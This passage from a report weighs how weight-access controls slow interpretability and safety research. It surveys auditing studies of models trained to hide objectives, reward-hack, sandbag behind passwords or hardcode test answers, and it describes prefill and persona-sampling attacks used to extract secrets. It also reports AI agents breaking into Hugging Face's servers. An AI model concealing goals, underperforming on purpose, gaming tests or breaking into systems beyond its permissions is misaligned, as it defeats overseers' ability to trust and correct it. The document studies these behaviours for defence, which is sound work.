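2. NNsight does not run the code at once. It records the code as an intervention graph, a list of simple operations with arrows showing which result feeds into which.
3. NNsight sends the graph to the server, which allows only operations on an approved list and blocks direct access to the weights.
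4. The server runs the model and carries out the operations in the graph at the right moments. Some arrows copy a value out of the model's computation, and others put a changed value back.
5. The server returns only what the researcher chose to save. In this case, the output shows that the model now continues with "lie".

The graph may not contain loops, so an experiment cannot use a late layer's result to change an earlier layer in the same run. Experiments can otherwise be quite elaborate, because NNsight supports all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write their models, and can compute gradients.

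Researchers can even imitate some changes to the weights. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, then changing *W* by an amount *D* gives

(*W* + *D*)*x* = *Wx* + *Dx*.

Instead of changing a layer's weight matrix from *W* to *W* + *D*, a researcher can add *Dx* to the layer's output, where *x* is the layer's input. This has the same effect on every later layer. It works when the researcher already knows *D*, but it is harder when *D* depends on the existing weights. For example, in an experiment that removes the smallest tenth of the weights, someone has to read the weights to identify that tenth.

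Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NDIF on activation patching, a standard technique that copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another to find out which part of the model carries a piece of information. They used a batch of 32 prompts and models of up to 66 billion parameters. On a computing cluster used in the ordinary way, the time to load a model grew almost in proportion to its size. NDIF avoided this wait because its models were already loaded. The network added a roughly constant delay to each request, but NDIF was still faster for models of about three billion parameters or more.

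They also compared NDIF with Petals, another system for sharing large models, over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems ran a model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals sends activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. NDIF changes them on the server and can reduce the result there to a single number per prompt. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens, with 20 kilobytes of activations per token, one layer's activations total 12.8 megabytes, while 32 numbers take about 128 bytes. An egress cap would therefore slow patching badly on Petals but have almost no effect on NDIF's method.

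NNsight has some features that would help researchers who have to wait for approval or a place in a queue. According to its guide to version 0.5 and later, a researcher can group several experiments into one request, with later experiments using the results of earlier ones. The researcher can also check the sizes of all the arrays in an experiment without running the full model, which catches a common kind of mistake before the request is sent.

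NDIF's results on speed are encouraging, but they are little evidence of whether the design would protect secret weights. The service hosts openly available models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which an attacker can download anyway. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thought companies could technically offer the same access to their private models, but they were judging the design, and the approved list has not been tested against anyone trying to steal something valuable.

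Anthropic chose a different trade-off in Garçon, an internal system from 2021 that let researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster by running any code they liked. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out, this made it unsafe for several people to share one running model, so each user needed a separate copy, which is expensive. A system like this can be remote and convenient and still give its users direct access to the weights.

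### Whether reading and adding activations is enough

In October 2025, readers of Shlegeris's post on Tinker debated how much interpretability research a similar service could support. One suggested adding a few operations for working with activations, enough to train probes, but expected them to cover only a small part of the research. Another thought a significant majority of interpretability work on the strongest models would be possible if researchers could save and add to residual streams, even at a single layer. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and adds its result to, and it is the main route for information through the model. A third said the field had largely given up complicated experiments on attention heads, which move information between tokens, and now worked almost entirely with residual streams.

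Sceptics objected that if a researcher's own function changes an activation in the middle of a run, the server has to wait for the researcher's computer to calculate and return the result, which delays everyone who shares the model. They also objected that each extra operation gives attackers more options, because operations that are safe alone may break the system's security when combined.

NNsight addresses the delay by running researchers' changes on the same machines as the model, as the comparison with Petals shows. It addresses the security objection less well. NNsight's engineers had told one participant that there was little danger of malicious code because the permitted operations are so simple. But the participant conceded that accepting researchers' operations at all still leaves far more open to attack than Tinker's approach does, and that the benefit might not be worth the risk.

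The number of possible pairs of operations gives a rough sense of the difference. Tinker has five basic operations, if creating and downloading a LoRA are included, so a security reviewer would have 10 pairs to check. Adding one operation that reads activations and one that changes them raises the number to 21. NNsight supports 217 operations, which make 23,436 pairs. Most of these operations are harmless arithmetic, so the count exaggerates the danger, but nobody could review all the pairs by hand, and an attack might combine more than two operations.

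*vLLM-Lens*, a later tool released in April 2026 on a UK government software account, shows how much researchers can do with the smaller set. It adds two main options to a popular program for running models quickly. One returns the residual stream, and the other adds a chosen vector to it, a technique called steering. In its developers' test, generating 1,000 answers from a model with 30 billion parameters took about 20% longer when they also saved every token's activations at one layer. On Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, testing three lie-detecting probes on 371 conversations took under four and a half minutes.

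*vLLM-Lens* is a research tool for people who already hold the weights, and does not itself protect them. But a company could offer the same two options through a secure server, and its researchers could then train probes, steer models and collect data for sparse autoencoders. The developers say the tool covers a fairly small subset of "top-down" techniques, which locate or alter information in a model without fully explaining how the model processes it. Researchers who want to trace that processing step by step need more than the tool offers. The optimists in the October debate were probably right about top-down work, which is a large part of current research, but their estimate does not apply to much beyond it.

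One participant suggested checking which important techniques an interface could support. The table shows this for a few common ones, based on the designs of Tinker, *vLLM-Lens* and NDIF.

| Technique | Tinker's operations | Reading and adding to residual streams | NDIF's approved operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training probes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steering | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training sparse autoencoders | No | Yes, with storage beside the model | Yes, with storage beside the model |
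| Activation patching | No | In the residual stream, by adding the difference between two runs | Yes |
| Studying attention heads | No | No | Yes |
| Tracing effects with gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Analysing the weights as data | No | No | No |

Interfaces are also becoming less restrictive to suit how researchers like to work. *vLLM-Lens* reports that intervention graphs were hard to debug and that an interface in the style of Garçon was in development. In version 0.5, NNsight moved away from the graph and began running the researcher's own code in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value from the model. Ordinary Python conditions work on real values, so the code can choose its next step based on an activation. A server that accepts such code has to confine it as a whole, which is harder than checking a list of permitted operations.

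### Work that needs the weights themselves

Some interpretability methods analyse the weights themselves, by looking for structure in a layer's matrices, comparing the matrices of two layers, or trying to split a model's weights into parts that each perform one job. Activations show what a model computed on particular inputs, while the weights also determine what it would do on inputs nobody has tried. That matters for mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out the computation inside a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveys the branch's unsolved problems. Its contributors came from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, which companies' weight controls affect very differently. Academics can freely analyse the weights of open models but not those of the strongest private ones.

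A company could run researchers' weight analyses on its own machines and send back a summary. This is harder to make safe than summarising activations, because the result of a weight analysis may describe the weights, whereas a probe's accuracy is a single number that reveals hardly anything about them. The more useful the result is to the researcher, the more it may reveal. Someone would have to judge whether each new kind of result is safe to release.

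Methods that use gradients fall in between. NNsight can compute gradients with respect to activations without showing the researcher the weights, and Tinker already computes gradients for the LoRA on its server. The obstacle for these methods is building a safe service, so a company willing to pay for one could remove most of the burden.

### What it costs to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model

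Researchers who hold the weights also have a lot of engineering to do, so not all of their delay comes from security. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes this work in unusual detail. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. It needed activations from one layer for three billion tokens, about half of English Wikipedia, which took up about 33 terabytes even when compressed. Moving that much data out of a secure environment at one megabyte per second would take more than a year.

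Collecting the activations at 100 tokens per second would also have taken most of a year. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on each machine with eight GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Ten such machines finished the job in about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimated that a simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

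SGLang is fast because it rearranges the work, and the rearrangements make it difficult to tell which activation belongs to which token. It joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long list, cuts long documents into chunks, and splits the model across eight GPUs, so that no single GPU has the complete result at every point. Goodfire's engineers handled this in three main steps:

1. They captured the residual stream at a point where the GPUs had already combined their partial results, and copied it to a reserved area of GPU memory so the model could carry on without waiting.
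2. A separate process moved the copies to ordinary memory.
3. Another process sorted the data back into documents, labelled each activation with its position, compressed everything and wrote it to disk.

The same changes later let the engineers steer the model while it was reasoning. Goodfire did not say how many people were involved or how long they spent on it.

Security restrictions caused almost none of this work, since anyone could download Kimi K2. Researchers with unrestricted access to a company's strongest model would have to solve the same problems, or find a colleague who had. NNsight's developers also said that engineering barriers were part of the reason researchers studied smaller models than they could have. A good shared service could therefore make interpretability research faster than if every team wrote its own tools. Part of the delay that people attribute to access controls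 would exist without them.

Suppose a company spends 2,000 hours building an interface, and its interpretability team then runs 10,000 experiments a year that would each take two hours with direct access. If the interface adds six minutes to each experiment, the slowdown factor is 1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 1.15 in the first year and 1.05 in later years, once the interface is built, apart from maintenance. If the team instead keeps direct access but waits half an hour for approval before each experiment, the factor is 1.25 every year. The interface therefore slows the team much less, provided it supports all of the experiments.

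Security does add to the work of building the interface. Goodfire's engineers changed the program that loads and runs the weights, and a company with strict controls would want to review every such change. Engineers could do much of the development on a small or early model of the same architecture, where many of the same errors would show up, because the errors Goodfire dealt with came mostly from the way SGLang schedules its work. But whoever maintains the tool has to adapt it whenever the company changes its software for running models, which happens often at companies that compete on speed and price.

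### Interpretability inside an SL5 enclave

The draft SL5 standard raises a further difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues require signed code, and would also have the AI chips in a weight enclave check the signature on every piece of code before running it, down to the small programs that perform single mathematical operations. Signatures alone are not enough, because an attacker who controlled the chips' host computer could run permitted operations in an unplanned order to leak the weights. The sceptics in the October debate had a similar worry about adding operations to Tinker.

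The draft proposes two defences. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved sequence, which the draft calls task sequence attestation. Or engineers could merge many small operations into larger programs and verify that those do not leak data, individually or in combination.

Both defences suit repetitive work. A model that answers questions performs the same operations for every token, so a company could approve the sequence once and use it billions of times. Each interpretability experiment inserts something different into that sequence. A fixed interface that only copies the residual stream or adds a vector to it therefore looks much easier to accommodate than NNsight. Engineers could build the copying and adding into the approved program, with the vector as an input, whereas each new NNsight experiment would introduce an unfamiliar sequence.

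Another rule in the draft would require chips in the enclave to keep the attached computer from reading sensitive data in their memory, and to encrypt data before exporting it anywhere that computer can reach. Goodfire's method depends on an ordinary processor reading the activations, sorting them and writing them to disk. If the rule covered activations, an interpretability team using a method like this would have to do more of that work on the AI chips or send the encrypted data to another protected machine. The team would have to rewrite its tools, but each experiment need not be much slower afterwards.

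Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether these checks are feasible for training, running models, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. They add that today's chips don't meet several of their requirements and that new security features take years to design, so a company that wants them has to involve chip makers early. If the requests come mainly from large training and serving teams, they could easily leave out interpretability. The SL5 Task Force is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a profile page from the research training programme MATS. If the prototypes include an interpretability workload, they could show how much interpretability work can be done with a fixed set of approved operations.

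## Research results with and without access to weights

An interface can give interpretability researchers much of what they need, but only if someone builds it. Measuring what researchers lose without one would require giving similar investigators different access to the same model and comparing their results. A few alignment auditing experiments come close to this. Auditors look for unwanted behaviour that a model may conceal. To test auditing methods, researchers fine-tune a model to behave in a particular way, then ask investigators who don't know what the behaviour is to find it.

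### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known test in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three teams had the model's weights, while the fourth could only send prompts through an API, the kind of interface that companies offer to software developers.

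The three successful teams also had the model's training data, and the fourth did not. Someone who can search the training data may find text that points straight to the objective without using the weights, so the effect of the weights can't be separated from that of the training data. Only one team lacked both, so a difference in skill or luck could also explain why it failed. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the API.

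Safety staff working under a company's weight controls could prompt the model and perhaps read its training data, but could not examine its internals. None of the four teams had this combination of access.

The same study introduced user persona sampling, a black-box technique in which the investigator asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects its own replies, so the model may reveal the secret when writing as the user. In later tests, this technique was among the most effective.

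### Black-box and white-box tools on planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) directly compared methods with and without access to weights in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret with or without help from a particular technique.

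Black-box techniques did best. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefill attacks and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on two secrets, the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools, which read the model's likely next words at a middle layer or listed the active features of a sparse autoencoder, beat the baseline on the same two secrets, but by less. Almost no technique worked when the auditor asked directly about the secret word.

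The white-box tools helped more when the model was answering ordinary questions that required its secret than when it was refusing direct questions. A model can refuse without using the secret, and then its activations may not contain the secret.

In an earlier draft, white-box tools looked much better on the secret word. Two of the models had small, narrow training sets, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the advantage on that word disappeared. The way experimenters plant a secret can therefore determine which kind of access appears to matter.

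Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

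| Tools the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or plain text completion | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Persona sampling, with the helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with the helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
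| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered the rate by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty did badly partly because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

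These success rates give a rough slowdown factor. An investigator who succeeds with probability *p* on each run needs 1/*p* runs on average. On the easiest models, that is 2.1 runs with white-box tools and 2.5 with ordinary chat, a factor of 1.17. On the models with stronger training, the investigator would finish sooner without the white-box tools. The estimate favours white-box tools, because an investigator without them could use the helper model instead. It also assumes that the investigator can recognise the right answer, which is rarely possible in a real audit.

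The benchmark has two weaknesses as evidence about access. The agent got one extra tool at a time, so the benchmark did not test whether white-box tools add anything to the best black-box ones. The agent was also poor at using what it found. For a model that cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A skilled person might have followed up on those features.

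In both studies, "black-box" access also includes more than a public chat window provides. Prefilling, persona sampling and plain text completion require an interface that lets the investigator write any part of the conversation. A company could easily offer such an interface to its own staff and to outside auditors without exposing the weights.

### When the model doesn't explain itself

Prompting may succeed in these tests only because the models can describe their own behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 720 copies of a small, two-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model was given ten facts about a car, of which only one to four mattered, and decided whether to buy it. Some copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a convincing false explanation, and some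 learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and predicted others.

| Information the agent had | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus the best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

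Asking the model was the best method when its explanations were truthful. When they weren't, methods using gradients were three to five points more accurate than methods using only the ten decisions, while other white-box tools added almost nothing. The gradient methods did even better at the narrower task of identifying which facts mattered. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient methods measured how much each fact affected the decision, whereas the other tools mostly detected which facts were present. NDIF already computes gradients for researchers who never see the weights, so the only kind of white-box access that helped here does not require direct access to the weights.

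Other tests fit this pattern. *How to train your model organism* reports a correlation of 0.79 between the success of black-box audits and how often a model mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), prompting did not expose models trained to secretly favour one party unless the auditors knew which party it was. This result does not show that white-box tools would have succeeded.

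A model's internals can also contain information that its answers do not. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examines whether 11 open models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Probes that read activations generally detected the difference better than the models' own answers did. The contrast was sharpest in a model with one billion parameters, where the probe scored 0.873 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and the model's answers were right 50.8% of the time. The two measures are not strictly comparable, and a model that small may just be bad at answering the question. Still, an auditor who relied on its answers would have concluded that it could not tell the difference.

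### A game about hidden abilities

The UK AI Security Institute gave investigators more access partway through a study of sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it could (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

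In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, prompt the models and use probes, but could not train the models or compute gradients. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked examples. They identified the sandbagger they had missed and got two models right, which is still worse than guessing.

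Black-box methods failed mainly because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. Probes did better and flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives caused false alarms. Fine-tuning was the most useful method, because training on a single correctly answered test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

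The gain from one correct model to two is too small to mean much, and the investigators had spent longer on the models by then. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and so few models cannot support statistical conclusions. But the most useful method was fine-tuning, which a service like Tinker can provide. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adds to the case for such services. Training a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours even when the auditor did not know what triggered them. Nobody has compared this method with other ways of auditing.

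### Behaviour that nobody planted

All these experiments used behaviour that researchers had trained into the models, and fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject leaves traces that are easy to read. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that models show on their own. For example, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, taking inputs named "max" and "min" for the limits of a range. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

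The researchers collected thousands of such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for agents using models from three companies.

The tools had helped in earlier tests because a planted secret stands out from the conversation. For example, an auditor sees gold represented in the model's activations when nobody has mentioned gold. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, and the tools list it along with everything else without showing that it caused the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not be enough to identify the cause, and that researchers may need to study the weights or trace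 the computation step by step. The activations may also contain the information, in which case better tools would find it.

The test also excluded methods that change activations during a run, such as steering and activation patching, because they come close to performing the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Researchers with white-box access would use these methods, so the test understates what they can do. However, an investigator with only black-box access could edit the prompt and observe the result, and a full investigation of one behaviour this way cost about one or two dollars.

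Editing prompts does not settle some questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. To find out, an investigator would need an edit that changes only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic has used interpretability on such questions in the safety reports it publishes with its models, for instance to look for awareness of being tested that a model does not mention. No other method can check the answers, so nobody knows how often these white-box tools are right, and a team that loses them has no substitute.

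The auditing experiments therefore give less support to the case against weight controls than the four-team result suggests. In most direct comparisons, good black-box tools equalled or beat white-box ones. White-box access helped most where models' outputs explained their behaviour badly or not at all. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that prompting worked best on models whose outputs disclosed their bias, which may explain this. Such cases could become more common if more capable models are better at concealing information. None of the experiments tested the change that many security controls make, from direct access to the weights to an interface for reading activations.

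### Post-training without the weights

For capabilities research, the closest thing to an experiment is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), in which Thinking Machines compared LoRA with changing all of a model's weights. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and it is the method used by customers of Tinker, which Thinking Machines sells. If LoRA gave worse results, post-training teams would have good reason to want direct access to the weights.

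The company trained Llama and Qwen models with full fine-tuning and with LoRAs of rank 1 to 512. The rank is the number of columns in each of the two thin matrices. The company tried many learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Comparing the methods at a single rate would have made one of them look worse than it is.

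LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked solutions, as long as it covered all the layers and had a high enough rank. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines explains this by the small amount of information in such training. In one experiment, a model attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each. If each attempt teaches the model about one bit, roughly whether the answer was right, the run contains about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for that model has about three million weights, more than enough to store that information. LoRA also needs only about two thirds as much arithmetic per training pass as full fine-tuning.

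LoRA does worse when the data exceed what it can store. Earlier research put the limit at about two bits per weight, and ordinary text contains about one bit per token. A rank-256 LoRA on an eight-billion-parameter model has 700 million weights, so by this rough count it would fill up after 1.4 billion tokens, while pre-training uses tens of trillions. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when the model processed many examples at each step.

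Most post-training research could therefore move to a service that holds the weights, while pre-training could not. This conclusion calls for caution because Thinking Machines benefits from it, and its reinforcement learning tests used models of about eight billion parameters and mathematics problems, which have clear right answers. A company training a model a hundred times larger on long, open-ended tasks might find differences that these tests were too small to show.

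The result helps safety researchers as well, since most of the alignment papers that Bucknall and Trager counted involved fine-tuning. But equal performance is not always enough for safety work. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. This doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a model that solves more problems, but it could mislead a researcher who studies a LoRA version to learn how a company's training changed its model internally. LoRA is therefore a better substitute for full fine-tuning in capabilities research than in that part of safety research.

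### Researchers outside the companies

Academics have worked for years without the weights of the strongest private models, which makes their research a rough natural experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers for their work on NDIF (January 2025 version). They recorded the largest open model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. A small number studied models that scored 70% or more.

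Secrecy does not explain most of that gap, because researchers did not use the better open models that were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly blamed engineering difficulties. Running a model with 530 billion parameters took about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines. If most outside researchers did not study the best weights they could download, access to a company's private weights would probably not have changed their work much.

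The survey is now out of date, because the experiments on natural behaviour included an open model with 397 billion parameters, and Goodfire has trained a sparse autoencoder on one with a trillion. But it is still a reason not to blame weight controls for everything outsiders cannot do.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, set out what researchers can learn from a closed model, which they define as one that returns only text. They describe three problems:

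- **Versions change.** A company may update or withdraw a model without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.
- **The model is part of a larger system.** Hidden instructions, filters and search tools affect the answers, so a researcher cannot tell what the model itself contributed.
- **The output leaves things out.** Without the probabilities of particular words, a researcher cannot measure, for example, whether the model considers a grammatical sentence likelier than an ungrammatical one.

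One paper concludes that mechanistic interpretability is impossible on closed models. It finds that open weights are only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data or code. Closed models are enough to prove that a behavior is possible, since one harmful answer shows that the model can give it.

A company's safety staff would not face most of these problems. Weight controls don't stop them from keeping the model version fixed during a study, switching off the filters or reading word probabilities. Only the lack of word probabilities resembles a restriction on weights, and an interface could provide them. Outside researchers also have less computing power and fewer colleagues who know how the company trained its model, so their difficulties cannot show how much weight controls alone would slow the company's own staff.

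University researchers who work on optimizers or post-training also lack the weights of the strongest models. No similar survey measures how much this slows their work, so the outsiders' experience is weak evidence about which kind of research suffers more.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

Open-weight models trail the strongest private ones by some months, but anyone can study their internals, and most of the auditing experiments above used open models. If safety researchers can develop their methods on open models, they need the private weights only to apply those methods, so restricting access slows them less. In the earlier calculation, an interpretability team that spent 60% of its time on tasks needing the weights had a slowdown of 1.6. If open models could replace the private one for three quarters of those tasks, only 15% of the team's time would go to tasks needing the private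 weights, and the slowdown would fall to 1.15.

That argument is strong for developing methods, because researchers who build a tool to read activations in an open model with hundreds of billions of parameters have already solved many of the problems they would meet in a private one. They can also publish their models and data so that others can check the work, which a company's own staff often cannot do.

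But methods do not always transfer. The study of evaluation awareness found that the layer where a probe works best changes with a model's size, so a probe built for one model may need rebuilding for another. In *AuditBench*, the tools that worked differed between the two training methods, and a company's training may differ from both. The activation-reading tools that succeeded on planted secrets failed on natural behaviour in open models, and no one had yet tried them on a private one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) warns that findings from small models and simple tasks may not hold in realistic settings.

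Researchers usually develop interpretability methods because of the danger from powerful models, but the owners of those models often keep them private. A study of an open model can show that a lie detector works on that model, but not whether a company's new model lies, because two models with equal test scores may have learned different things from different data.

Capabilities researchers can more easily use other models in place of restricted ones. Someone who develops an optimizer on small models expects the company to test it in the main training run, which will happen anyway. A safety assessment of the finished model is separate work, often needed before release. It may take few hours compared with the research behind it, but researchers have to do it on that model rather than on an open one.

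Researchers can therefore use open models for much of the work of inventing safety methods, but open models are a poor substitute for a restricted model when the aim is to find out whether that particular model is safe.

### The missing comparison

No published study has put safety and capabilities researchers under the same restriction and measured what each group produced. The audits counted how often investigators found a behaviour, *LoRA Without Regret* measured how well a model learned, and the survey recorded which models researchers chose. These results can't be put on one scale, and they don't show how much restricted access slows either group, because none of the studies measured how long the research took.

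A company could run the missing experiment by listing ordinary tasks from its safety and capabilities departments, such as training a probe, testing a quantized model or comparing two reward schemes, and randomly assigning each task to be done with direct access to the weights or through an interface. It would then record how many hours each task took and whether anyone finished it.

People are difficult subjects for such an experiment because they get faster as they learn an interface, they know which kind of access they have, and a company cannot spare many of them. AI agents avoid some of these problems. Sheshadri and colleagues could run the same investigation 16 times on every model with every set of tools because their investigator was an agent, which starts each run with no memory of the last. Researchers could do the same with capabilities tasks and give the agents doing safety and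 capabilities work identical restrictions. The results would apply most directly to research done by agents, and would not include the days a person spends waiting for a colleague's approval unless the experimenters built that wait into the test.

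## What researchers and security staff report

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence of how the controls hinder research comes from people who work under them. The most useful account would come from someone who had requested a company's weights, waited for them, and knew how long colleagues in other departments waited, but no such person has come forward. Staff and former staff have described secrecy rules, slow reviews and awkward trade-offs, mostly in passing, and journalists have quoted others anonymously. Much of what they describe concerns who may know about a project rather than who may access the weights.

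### Product and capabilities staff

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a system called "tenting", under which only a project's approved members could see its code and data. Employees working on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had permission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

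One person told the newspaper that the system "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," and that OpenAI later gave more people the particular information they needed without the rest. SiliconANGLE linked the rules to harder collaboration between teams and slower development.

None of the published summaries of the article identifies the person's job or which teams complained. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* refers only to "increased friction among staff". Wilkins notes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the rules covered matters such as new products and algorithms, so the people they affected daily were probably the ones building those things. The rules would also have affected safety staff, because someone who wants to test a new model before release has to be admitted to its tent first.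 Under an all-or-nothing rule, the project's leaders have to show that person every secret or none.

OpenAI also kept its internal systems off the internet unless someone explicitly approved a connection. The Decoder describes this as a way to keep weights from leaking, so it is the measure most relevant to the dispute about access. But the complaint that the Financial Times quoted was about tenting, and the summaries contain no complaints about the internet block. The article is good evidence that secrecy slowed some people at OpenAI in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about weight controls.

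Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding product Codex, described the same culture after he left. He called the company "a very secretive place", according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports that OpenAI split information among separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, yet his team launched Codex in seven weeks. A product team can work quickly when it has access to everything it needs, but safety teams are less often in that position because they study every team's work. French-Owen was describing one launch, though, and his team might have finished sooner without the permissions.

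Company statements mention two larger delays to capabilities work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security, according to Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Both companies described holding up whole projects, which takes far more calendar time than an approval queue, but their statements don't show the daily burden on individual researchers.

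### Security staff and their advisers

People who design security have spoken more openly about its costs than people who work under it. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, has discussed those costs with staff at several AI companies. In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. The most advanced might have begun on SL4, and some were well behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment, since companies do not publish their levels.

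She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own computers, including laptops. RAND's SL2 already prohibits this, so some researchers in early 2025 were working under very light restrictions. They could not have experienced how strict controls would affect their work, so anything they said then about friction would understate the effect of strict controls.

Thiergart doubted that companies could copy the methods governments use to protect secret programmes. In her view:

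- Security clearances take too long, and a large share of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens.
- Most engineers would refuse to move to a remote site beside a data centre.
- Extreme compartmentalisation of information "would incur prohibitive productivity costs".

She was speaking about the whole industry and did not compare safety research with capabilities research. She warned that dividing information among staff could reduce productivity, but she was less worried about the downsides of locking up the weights themselves, which she thought companies should do as soon as possible.

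At SL5, though, she listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models at all. If they could not, product teams could no longer serve customers, and evaluators could no longer prompt the model. That would stop the large body of safety research that weight controls otherwise do not affect.

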